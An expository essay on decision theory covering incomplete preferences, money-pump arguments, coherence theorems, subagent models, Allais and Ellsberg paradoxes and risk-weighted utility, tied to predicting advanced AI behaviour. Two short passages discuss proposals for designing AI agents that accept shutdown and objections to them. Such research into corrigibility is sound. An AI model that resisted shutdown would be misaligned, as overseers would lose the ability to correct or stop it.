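Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Suppose you are choosing between two pots, each with ten dollar bills in it. You have no preference, but if someone adds a dollar to either pot, you will want that one. You are indifferent, so any improvement to one side breaks the tie. Now suppose you are choosing between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference here either, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give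 you one. This is a preferential gap, meaning that you don't rank the egg at least as high as the album or the album at least as high as the egg.

No utility function can represent this gap. You prefer neither the egg nor the album, so we would give them the same number. For the same reason, we would give the album and the egg plus a dollar the same number. The egg would then have the same number with or without the dollar, but you prefer it with the dollar.

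Gaps can also show up in behaviour. Suppose an agent has an egg and freely swaps it for an album, though at other times it chooses the egg. We then offer it the egg plus a dollar in return for the album. An indifferent agent would always accept. If this one often refuses, and its preferences haven't changed, it has a gap between the egg and the album.

Leonard Savage knew about this difficulty and avoided it by working with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation must hold in at least one direction between any two options, so it is automatically complete. But the difficulty then becomes a failure of transitivity. The egg-plus-dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the egg, yet the egg-plus-dollar is preferred to the egg.

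Many decision theorists think an agent can reasonably leave some pairs of options unranked. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness, the requirement to rank every pair, was "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and complain that the orthodox theory gives no advice to people who have them. People may lack the time to work out a ranking, or may not have thought of all the options.

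Gaps in people's preferences also matter when developers train AI on choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that the people choosing usually can't say the two answers are incomparable. If they have to pick, they may pick differently on different days, and a system that assumes complete preferences will treat the variation as irrationality.

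One of Thornley's readers doubted that an advanced AI would have gaps in its preferences, since it could think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which was more valuable. More thought may close a gap that comes from a lack of thought, but thinking takes resources and might never produce a ranking. Another reader pointed out that an agent that fills its gaps hastily may also make its preferences circular, which really would expose it to a money pump.

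### A two-step pump, and a way out of it

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar, and knows that it will receive two offers.

1. It can swap the egg and the dollar for the album.
2. If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg alone.

The agent has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it might accept both offers. It would then have only the egg, when it could have kept both the egg and the dollar. Decision theorists call such a course of action dominated, because another available course is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

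This pump is weaker than the one with the fruit, where the agent's preferences favoured every swap. Here they only permit both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It turned down the egg-plus-dollar when it took the album, and the egg alone is worse than that, so it refuses the second offer and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

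If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices, the policy never conflicts with its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences if it liked C even less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A. The same reasoning extends to longer sequences.

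An agent that doesn't know what options are coming can still end up worse off than it needed to be, even if its preferences are complete. Its lack of information might lead it to give up a good option in the hope of a better one that never arrives.

The policy as first stated could give absurd results when the agent learned something new. Suppose an agent holds a ticket with a 90% chance of paying $100 and turns down an offer of $50 for it. The ticket loses, and someone then offers $49 for it. An agent following the original policy would refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down, even though the ticket is now worthless. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning the option down.

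### Letting the past affect a choice

The policy makes an agent's choices depend on its history. Two agents with the same preferences might both have the album and be offered the egg, but one may refuse because it once turned down the egg with a dollar. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, and the egg with a dollar is no longer one of them.

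Gustafsson uses the principle that only the future matters to build a stronger money pump. Under this principle, swapping the album for the egg can't be irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer the album. But the two swaps together are irrational, because they lose the agent a dollar. Gustafsson also holds that any irrational sequence contains at least one irrational choice, so the first swap, of the egg and dollar for the album, must have been irrational. An agent must therefore always keep the egg and dollar if the alternative is a later choice between the egg and the album. Gustafsson then constructs a case in which this requirement and the agent's preferences together force it into a loss.

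Thornley replies that the coherence argument needs a different principle from Gustafsson's. Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents must have complete preferences, but the coherence argument is meant to predict what advanced AI will do. That prediction requires that advanced AI systems ignore options they can no longer reach. There is little reason to believe they will, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can save money by remembering what it turned down. Gustafsson has answered that the agent could also save the money by completing its preferences, and that once it has the album, it has no reason to care about an option that no longer exists. Thornley is willing to grant the second point, because the prediction fails if some advanced agents would still take account of what they turned down, whether or not they have a good reason to at that moment.

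Thornley has the stronger argument about the prediction. Many people care about what they have already given up, and a machine with a reliable memory could do so more consistently. The dispute about what rationality requires is over whether the past can give an agent a reason to choose one thing over another. The money pump argument can't settle that question, because whether it works depends on the answer.

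The policy also brings back some of the coherence argument, because each time the agent turns something down, it rules out some later choices. After turning down a wide enough range of options, it has to behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this but says that it may take a very long time or never happen. If it does happen, the resulting ranking depends partly on the order of the offers and on how the agent happened to choose, and nobody could have used that ranking to predict the agent's earlier choices.

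### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley's title annoyed some readers, who thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously a coherence theorem. One compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley used "coherence theorems" to mean theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, and gave a long list of quotations in which others seem to use the term the same way.

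The list of theorems supports Thornley on the substance, however readers choose to use the word. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show how someone can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they only constrain the agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

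The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell responded in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) with a theorem that doesn't involve trades or tricksters. Their agent moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps. It always knows where it is and where each act will take it, and only its final state can have value. They prove that some policies cannot be the best way to pursue any values over final states, except the trivial values that rate all final states equally.

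If an agent always stays in the room where it starts, in a house with three rooms that are each one step from the other two, then staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the other rooms. The same is true of the bedroom and the hall, so all three rooms must be worth the same. The general proof works backwards from the last step. If at some step the agent chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another, the final state it reaches from A must be worth exactly as much as the one it reaches from B. Wentworth and Lorell add that the result extends to agents that are only nearly optimal, where the two values can differ by a small margin. The proof does not extend to agents that are unsure which state they are in.

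The theorem answers the objection that nobody will actually run money pumps, but it doesn't show that an agent with gaps loses anything. Suppose one step remains. If the agent has the egg and can swap it for the album, it keeps the egg. If it has the album and can swap it for the egg-plus-dollar, it keeps the album. If it can have the egg with or without the dollar, it takes the dollar. These choices are all optimal only if the three options have equal value, so the agent isn't maximising anything interesting. Yet it never took something it liked less than the alternative. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about the preferences revealed by an agent's choices, whatever other preferences we may attribute to it. But values inferred from these choices would give the dollar no weight, so we couldn't use them to predict that the agent will take the dollar when it can.

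### Several utility functions at once

Using several utility functions instead of one makes it possible to represent an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the agent judges every option by two functions, one for its market value and one for what it means to the family. The agent ranks A at least as high as B only if A scores at least as high on both, so it leaves the pair unranked when each option scores higher on a different function.

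| Option | Market value | Family meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 2 |
| Egg plus a dollar | 10.1 | 2 |
| Album | 1 | 9 |
| Grandfather's watch | 6 | 6 |

The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the plain egg, because it scores higher on market value and the same on family meaning. The agent doesn't prefer either version of the egg to the album, because the functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and the dollar is too small to change that. A single function couldn't represent this pattern.

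Aumann showed in 1962 that, without completeness, a single utility function can still agree with all the preferences an agent has. But such a function also ranks the pairs that the agent doesn't rank, so one can't tell from the function which pairs those are. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a stronger result for preferences over lotteries that obey transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. Under mild technical conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Most of the framework therefore still holds without completeness. If all the functions rank lotteries the same way, the agent behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

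The set has an odd consequence when options involve risk. An even chance of the egg or the album has an expected value of 5.5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the watch, which scores 6 on both, to this gamble. But it doesn't prefer the watch to the egg or to the album. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that forbids this: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this axiom conflicts with independence.

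The example weakens the axiom's appeal. A cautious person might choose the watch because it does reasonably well on both counts, while the gamble is certain to do badly on one of them. Still, people who accept gaps in the ranking must give up either the axiom or independence, and both seem plausible at first.

### Agents as committees

A set of utility functions can also be pictured as a committee in which every member has a veto, an idea Wentworth developed in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms to a pizza with only one of them, and prefers a pizza with either one to plain cheese. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. One committee member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each vetoes any trade that leaves it worse off.

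Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without circles over a finite number of options, though some preferences need more members than others. He also uses committees to describe systems whose preferences depend on their past, such as financial markets. A market is efficient in that nobody can easily extract money from it, but economists have shown that it generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is spread among the traders, and past trades change that. Wentworth's suggestion that human behaviour also approximates a committee's choices is more speculative. It fits the common experience of inner conflict, but the test he sketches would require an AI to calculate a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in their brain, which he expects to become possible only someday. His argument also doesn't cover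 uncertainty.

The veto rule blocks Chang's pump, because the committee never gives up the egg-plus-dollar for the album. But the rule fails when the swaps run the other way. If the agent has the plain egg and can swap it for the album, and then the album for the egg-plus-dollar, the committee vetoes the first swap and misses out on the dollar.

This weakness led Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps of this kind can do better by its own standards if it completes its preferences. Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and must both agree to any swap. The three toppings that matter have these utilities:

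| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they keep what they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

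When one kind of offer is more common than the other, the contract has to involve chance. If the pair are three times as likely to start with anchovy, David gives up his veto with probability one third. The chance of ending up with anchovy then stays the same, and the contract turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit to more complete ones, until a single utility function describes them.

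They acknowledge the argument's weak points, which are that John and David must expect the same offers and must plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. Thornley objects that the argument depends mostly on the second condition. If John and David could see that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could accept the first swap without a contract and keep the gaps in their preferences. If they can't see it, they won't know they are missing anything, so they will feel no pressure to change.

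Completing a preference doesn't always help a short-sighted agent either. Suppose it picks the egg with probability p and the album otherwise. Half the time, picking the album would have led to the egg plus a dollar, and half the time, picking the egg would have led to the album plus a dollar. The agent misses a dollar with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. A firm preference helps only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others.

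But a developer, or a training process that rewards good results over many tasks, could shape a short-sighted agent so that it stops missing such opportunities. Thornley grants that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid. This seems to be the strongest argument from money pumps to the conclusion that utility functions can describe AI systems, but it depends on facts about training that no theorem establishes.

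### Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes what a committee becomes if it does complete its preferences. Suppose that each member obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the committee as a whole obeys them too, and that whenever all the members agree about two lotteries the committee agrees with them. Then the committee's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions:

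U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ.

The reason is roughly that the committee is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, so its utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility, and it must average the committee's in the same way. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, possibly plus a constant, behaves this way.

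John and David fit Harsanyi's theorem. If each has a weight of 1, pepperoni scores 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3, which is the ranking their contract produces. For the egg and the album, the ranking depends on the weights. The egg wins by 6 to 5 if market value and family meaning each have a weight of 0.5, but the album wins by 6.6 to 4.4 if market value has a weight of 0.3 and family meaning 0.7. Either set of weights removes the gap, but the theorem doesn't determine which to use. Someone who couldn't choose between the egg and the album will probably find it just as hard to choose between the weights.

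A committee may also have reasons not to become a single maximiser. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum leaves no room for fairness in how a group decides. If two people both want the last ticket and count equally, giving it to one of them is exactly as good under the sum as tossing a coin, though many groups would insist on the coin. Members also have an incentive to exaggerate if their weights depend on how strongly they say they feel. Richard Ngo's 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* keeps the committee model and treats agents of every size, from parts of a mind to whole societies, as coalitions of smaller agents.

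Some researchers want to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they accept being switched off. Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Benavoli and colleagues recommend combining incomplete preferences with lexicographic ones, in which obeying a shutdown order outranks any amount of success at the task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents of Thornley's kind will perform worse, because they choose at random between short and long runs even when a longer run would let them do far more good.

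## Whether preferences over risks must be averages

An agent could rank every pair of options without cycles and still not maximise expected utility. The averaging comes from the independence axiom, which requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when a third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai describes the axiom as requiring that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world not depend on what it thinks happens in the others. The agent can then value each world separately and take a weighted average.

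Independence concerns prizes that exclude each other. If someone gets an apple when a coin lands heads and an orange when it lands tails, the two can't go well or badly together, because the person never has both. One of Dai's readers suggested a counterexample to independence in which someone prefers a Nintendo to a PlayStation if they also get a Nintendo game, but prefers the PlayStation if they also get a PlayStation game. This isn't a counterexample, because the person gets the console and the game together, and one is useless without the other.

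### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many sensible people violate independence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version of these choices to 72 people for a 1979 paper. The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. The choices are easiest to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them.

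| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: A | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 18% |
| Problem 1: B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| Problem 2: C | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 83% |
| Problem 2: D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

No utility function fits someone who chooses B and C. Since the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0. Choosing B over A then means that

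u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400), and so 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500).

Choosing C over D means that

0.33·u(2,500) > 0.34·u(2,400).

These contradict each other, however much or little the person values an extra hundred pounds.

The table shows where independence comes in. Within each problem, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so under the axiom they should make no difference. If we cover that column, the two problems are identical. People who choose B and C tend to explain that in Problem 1 they could have had 2,400 for certain, so even a small risk of nothing seems foolish, while in Problem 2 they will probably get nothing anyway. For them, how much a chance of nothing counts depends on what else could have happened. (One response is to treat the regret as part of the outcome.)

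### How reliably people choose this way

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe choices like these. People in this theory value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. As Tversky and Kahneman (1992) summarise it, the value curve flattens out for larger gains and larger losses, and is steeper for losses than for gains. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). If v is the value of a gain, choosing B and C requires

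[1 − w(0.66)]·v(2,400) > w(0.33)·v(2,500) > w(0.34)·v(2,400).

So the decision weights w(0.66) and w(0.34) must add up to less than 1, although the probabilities themselves must add up to 1. This shortfall makes certainty especially attractive.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Kahneman and Tversky had based their theory on 13 comparisons between pairs of questions, and 12 of these came out the same way in the pooled data from all countries. The comparisons that test for the attraction of certainty, including Allais's, held in every country. The exceptions all involved the claim that people who avoid risks with gains will seek them with losses. Most effects were weaker than in 1979, and about 44% of the choices fitted expected utility.

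This replication shows that the original questions still produce the original pattern, but other versions of Allais's problem often don't. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, analysed 81 experiments and called the finding fragile. The pattern is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top one, and the experimenters present the lotteries as simple lists of probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's version had all these features. But real money doesn't necessarily eliminate the violations. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, found that people departed from expected utility more often as the stakes rose.

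Some of the apparent violations may be noise. In another of the 1979 questions, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the experimenters cut both chances to a quarter of their original size, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Independence requires the same choice both times, since the second pair is the first mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. But cutting the chances also shrinks the difference in value between the gambles, so random errors will change more of the choices. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 people to put values on the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference for this pattern. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) responded in *Common ratio and common consequence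 effects arise from true preferences*, where they used a method that makes weaker assumptions about noise and concluded that the pattern does reflect people's preferences.

Prospect theory may not be the right replacement either. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) tested many combinations of prizes and probabilities and found patterns that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility can explain. Expected utility is clearly wrong as a general description of how people handle risk, but researchers disagree about how often it fails and what should replace it.

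### Ellsberg's urn

In Allais's problem people know the probabilities, but Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem shows a similar conflict when they don't. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes out than if a black one does. Most would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If p is their probability for black, the first preference requires 1/3 > p. The second requires 2/3 > 1 − p, so p > 1/3. No single probability fits both preferences, whatever the $100 is worth to them.

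These people seem to dislike betting on unknown odds. One way to model this is to assume that they consider every probability of black from 0 to 2/3 and judge each bet by its worst case. In the worst case, a bet on red has a one-third chance of winning and a bet on black has none, while "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance and "red or yellow" only one third. This reproduces both preferences. But the encyclopedia calls such a rule arguably much too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst case.

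### Whether the violators are making a mistake

None of these experiments shows that violating independence is reasonable, but Allais thought it was. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais offered the problem as an argument about "the rational man" and not the "real man". Savage, whose own theory includes a version of independence called the sure-thing principle, made the violating choices when Allais showed him the problem in 1952. After thinking it over, Savage decided he had made an error and changed his answer.

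Savage defended the principle on the grounds that a choice between two acts should depend only on the cases in which they lead to different outcomes. Thoma notes that the philosopher John Broome, who also defends the principle, accepts that this argument assumes reasons for action are themselves separable. Someone who cares about being certain of 2,400 cares about a feature of the whole lottery that no single ticket has.

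Not everyone reacts as Savage did. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments against whatever they had chosen and let them choose again, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern. In a later version with 147 people and real payments, 60 violated the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards, with 32 people switching to obeying it and 33 switching to violating it. Of the 61 final violations, 50 were in the direction Allais defended, while the earlier violations were split about equally between the two directions.

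Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) found more support for Savage. They asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, and 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of these people then violated it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the axiom. So some violations are mistakes that people want to correct, and others persist after people think about them. Neither result settles what is rational, because people can reflect and still be wrong. But it is hard to maintain that everyone who chooses B and C has failed to notice something.

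### Buchak's alternative to averaging

Prospect theory isn't much help to someone who thinks these violations are rational. A prospect theorist's agent may reverse a choice when someone describes the same prizes as losses instead of gains, and few people would defend that. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps ordinary utilities and probabilities, and adds a function r for how much the agent cares about the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If the outcomes run from worst to best with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and Pₖ is the probability of getting outcome k or something better, then

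REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of utility 0 or 10 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5, so the agent is more cautious than an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities.

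A milder function, r(p) = p^1.25, is enough to produce Allais's pattern, even for someone who values every pound equally. Option A is then worth

0 + r(0.99) × 2,400 + r(0.33) × 100 ≈ 0.9875 × 2,400 + 0.2501 × 100 ≈ 2,395.

Option B is worth 2,400, so the agent takes B. In the second problem, C is worth about 625 and D about 623, so the agent takes C. A zero has the same utility in all the options, but an extra 1% chance of avoiding it is worth more when it brings that chance to 100%.

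Expected utility can explain caution only if extra money matters less to people as they get richer. This explanation doesn't work well for small bets. Thoma cites a calculation by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about someone who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich they are. For an expected-utility maximiser, this implies that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least 9% for every $21 of added wealth. The decline compounds so quickly that the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large. Buchak's agent can refuse the small bet because of r, without having to refuse the larger one.

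Her theory also has odd results. Suppose again that r(p) = p², so the agent is indifferent between a certain 2.5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If a coin toss decides which of these it gets, it has a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 2.5 and a 25% chance of 10. This is worth 0.5625 × 2.5 + 0.0625 × 7.5 ≈ 1.9. The agent doesn't mind which option it gets but would give something up to avoid tossing a coin between them. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson (2024) defend a rival theory that accommodates Allais's choices and avoids this result.

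### Losing money as the uncertainty resolves

Because Buchak's formula gives every gamble a number, her agent's preferences are complete and transitive. This illustrates Dai's point that preferences can violate independence without being circular. Dai concludes that violating independence shouldn't by itself make an agent vulnerable to a money pump, since a pump generally requires circular preferences. But an agent can also be vulnerable if its preferences between the same prizes change as it learns about the draw.

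The standard argument splits Allais's draw into two stages. The agent first learns only whether its ticket is above 34.

- If the ticket is 35–100, the agent gets 2,400 in Problem 1 and nothing in Problem 2. It has no choice to make.
- If the ticket is 1–34, the agent chooses between 2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of 2,500.

The second branch is the same in both problems. An agent that considers only what can still happen will therefore make the same choice in both, so if it planned to get B in one and C in the other, it will break one of its plans.

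Take the agent with r(p) = p^1.25, and suppose it has option A.

1. Before the draw, it pays a pound to swap A for B, because B is worth 2,400 to it and A only 2,395.
2. If the ticket turns out to be above 34, it gets 2,400 less the pound. With A it would have had the full 2,400.
3. If the ticket is 34 or lower, it can swap its certain 2,400 for a 33/34 chance of 2,500. It now values that gamble at about 2,408, so it pays a second pound to swap.

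Whatever the ticket, the agent ends up with what A would have paid, minus one or two pounds. The loss is guaranteed, even though the agent never had circular preferences.

An agent that looks ahead can avoid this loss. It knows it would make the second swap, so it refuses the first and keeps A. But it would have preferred B, so it would pay up to about five pounds to have the later choice taken away. It would also pay not to hear about the ticket before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to pay to avoid free information. Thoma adds that Teddy Seidenfeld has described cases where even agents that look ahead end up with a sure loss.

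Peter Hammond and Edward McClennen turned this line of thought into a general result. Given some technical assumptions, an agent must maximise expected utility if it follows three rules:

- It chooses at each stage as it would if it had to fix a complete plan at the start.
- It treats whatever remains of a decision as if it were a new decision.
- It makes no plans that it can foresee it won't carry out.

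Few people reject the last rule. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina reject the second. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the daughter wins the toss, the son points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. The mother can reasonably refuse, because he has already had his chance. Similarly, an agent that swapped A for B to be certain of 2,400 can refuse the second swap because it has already decided to take no risk. McClennen calls this resolute choice.

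One objection in the encyclopedia is that an agent can't choose against its own preferences. If it refuses the second swap, either it prefers to keep to its plan, and keeping to it should count as part of the outcome, or it wasn't free to choose at that point. The objection has some force if a preference is just a disposition to choose at a given moment, but less if the agent has preferences over complete plans, because the resolute agent then does what it prefers. Machina argues that the second rule is so close to independence that it can't be used to defend independence.

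Resolute choice is therefore a good reply to the claim that agents that violate independence must lose money. An agent that ranks all its available policies by Buchak's formula, picks the best and carries it out will never end up with a policy it considered worse. To do this, it must know what offers are coming or be able to work out what it would have planned if it had known. An agent that can do neither has a practical reason to obey independence, whether or not rationality requires it.

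### Paying to avoid ever smaller risks

Continuity is the other axiom about risk. An agent violates it if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Bales shows what such an agent will make sacrifices for. The argument also assumes that there is an outcome A⁻ that is slightly worse than A but still better than B.

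1. The agent prefers A⁻ to B.
2. It prefers B to any gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, for every p below 1.
3. By transitivity, it prefers A⁻ to every such gamble.

If A⁻ is A minus a penny, the agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, one in a trillion or even smaller.

The agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its choice may look foolish. If it had kept its penny and the gamble, it might have ended up with C. Bales calls this only quasi-exploitation, because the agent paid to reduce a risk it cares about. Bales also doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid quasi-exploitation. A system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people affected might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. A swindler still couldn't easily take advantage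 of such a system. If someone promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether another use of the money was more likely to produce one.

Some philosophers want to drop continuity where catastrophes are involved. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches propose using lexicographic utilities to make the precautionary principle exact. Their agent compares options first by how well they avoid catastrophe, and considers ordinary benefits only to break ties. But almost every act slightly changes the chance of some disaster, so in practice ties would be very rare and ordinary benefits would almost never count. According to the encyclopedia, Orri Stefánsson makes a related criticism, that when catastrophes come in degrees, the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences between them. Bartha, DesRoches and Daniel Steel have replied.

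The same difficulty affects the shutdown proposal by Benavoli and colleagues. If an AI always put obedience first, even when comparing risks, it would abandon a valuable task to cut its chance of disobeying from one in a billion to one in two billion.

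## How much the framework says once outcomes can be described freely

People who choose B and C in Allais's problem can also argue that they never violated independence. Getting nothing with A is arguably worse than getting nothing with C, because it comes with regret. If so, these are different outcomes and can have different utilities. Suppose each pound has a utility of 1, getting nothing with C or D has a utility of 0, and getting nothing with A has a utility of r. Then C has an expected utility of 825 and D has 816. B has 2,400, and A has 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 + 0.01r = 2,409 + 0.01r. Any r below −900 puts B ahead of A, so a utility function fits both choices.

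Regret is a plausible reason to treat two outcomes as different. But the axioms don't limit what else the description of an outcome can include, so with enough detail a person can make any choice fit the axioms.

### Sen's dinner guest

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who faces a basket with one apple in it. She would like the apple, but it's rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. When the options are described only as "take an apple" and "take nothing", no preference relation fits her choices. A preference relation ranks two options the same way whatever else is on offer, but she ranks taking nothing higher when there is one apple and taking an apple higher when there are two.

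Sometimes a longer menu gives the chooser new information, which explains why their choice changes. But the guest would behave the same way even if she knew that a coin toss had decided how many apples went into the basket, so new information doesn't explain her choices. The usual solution is to describe the outcomes in more detail. She then has a valid ranking, with taking one of several apples first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

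The same method can make circular preferences consistent. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. If "staying at home after turning down the mountains" is a different outcome from "staying at home after turning down Rome", his preferences are no longer circular.

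Broome wanted to allow this for Maurice without allowing it for everyone. His rule is that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be a good enough reason to distinguish two outcomes, but the day a banana arrived is not, so someone who trades in circles can't use the date as an excuse. The drawback is that somebody has to judge which preferences are rational before applying the axioms, and much of the framework's appeal was that it required only consistency. The rule also doesn't exclude any distinctions between outcomes for someone who thinks all consistent preferences are acceptable.

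Dreier looked for a limit that doesn't require such judgements. Nobody can offer Maurice a direct choice between the two ways of staying at home, since each depends on what he has turned down. His behaviour therefore can't reveal which he prefers, or whether he distinguishes them at all. Dreier proposes asking him. If Maurice says that staying at home is the same to him either way, his preferences really are circular. This is a reasonable test for people who know their preferences and report them honestly. Using it on a machine requires either trusting the machine's reports or examining its internals to find its preferences.

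### A utility function for every policy

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah took fine description to its limit, as an objection to the coherence argument. Take any policy, and let the agent's utility at each step depend on its history so far, h, and its next act, a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses a after h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, the most it could get. So whatever the agent does, it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

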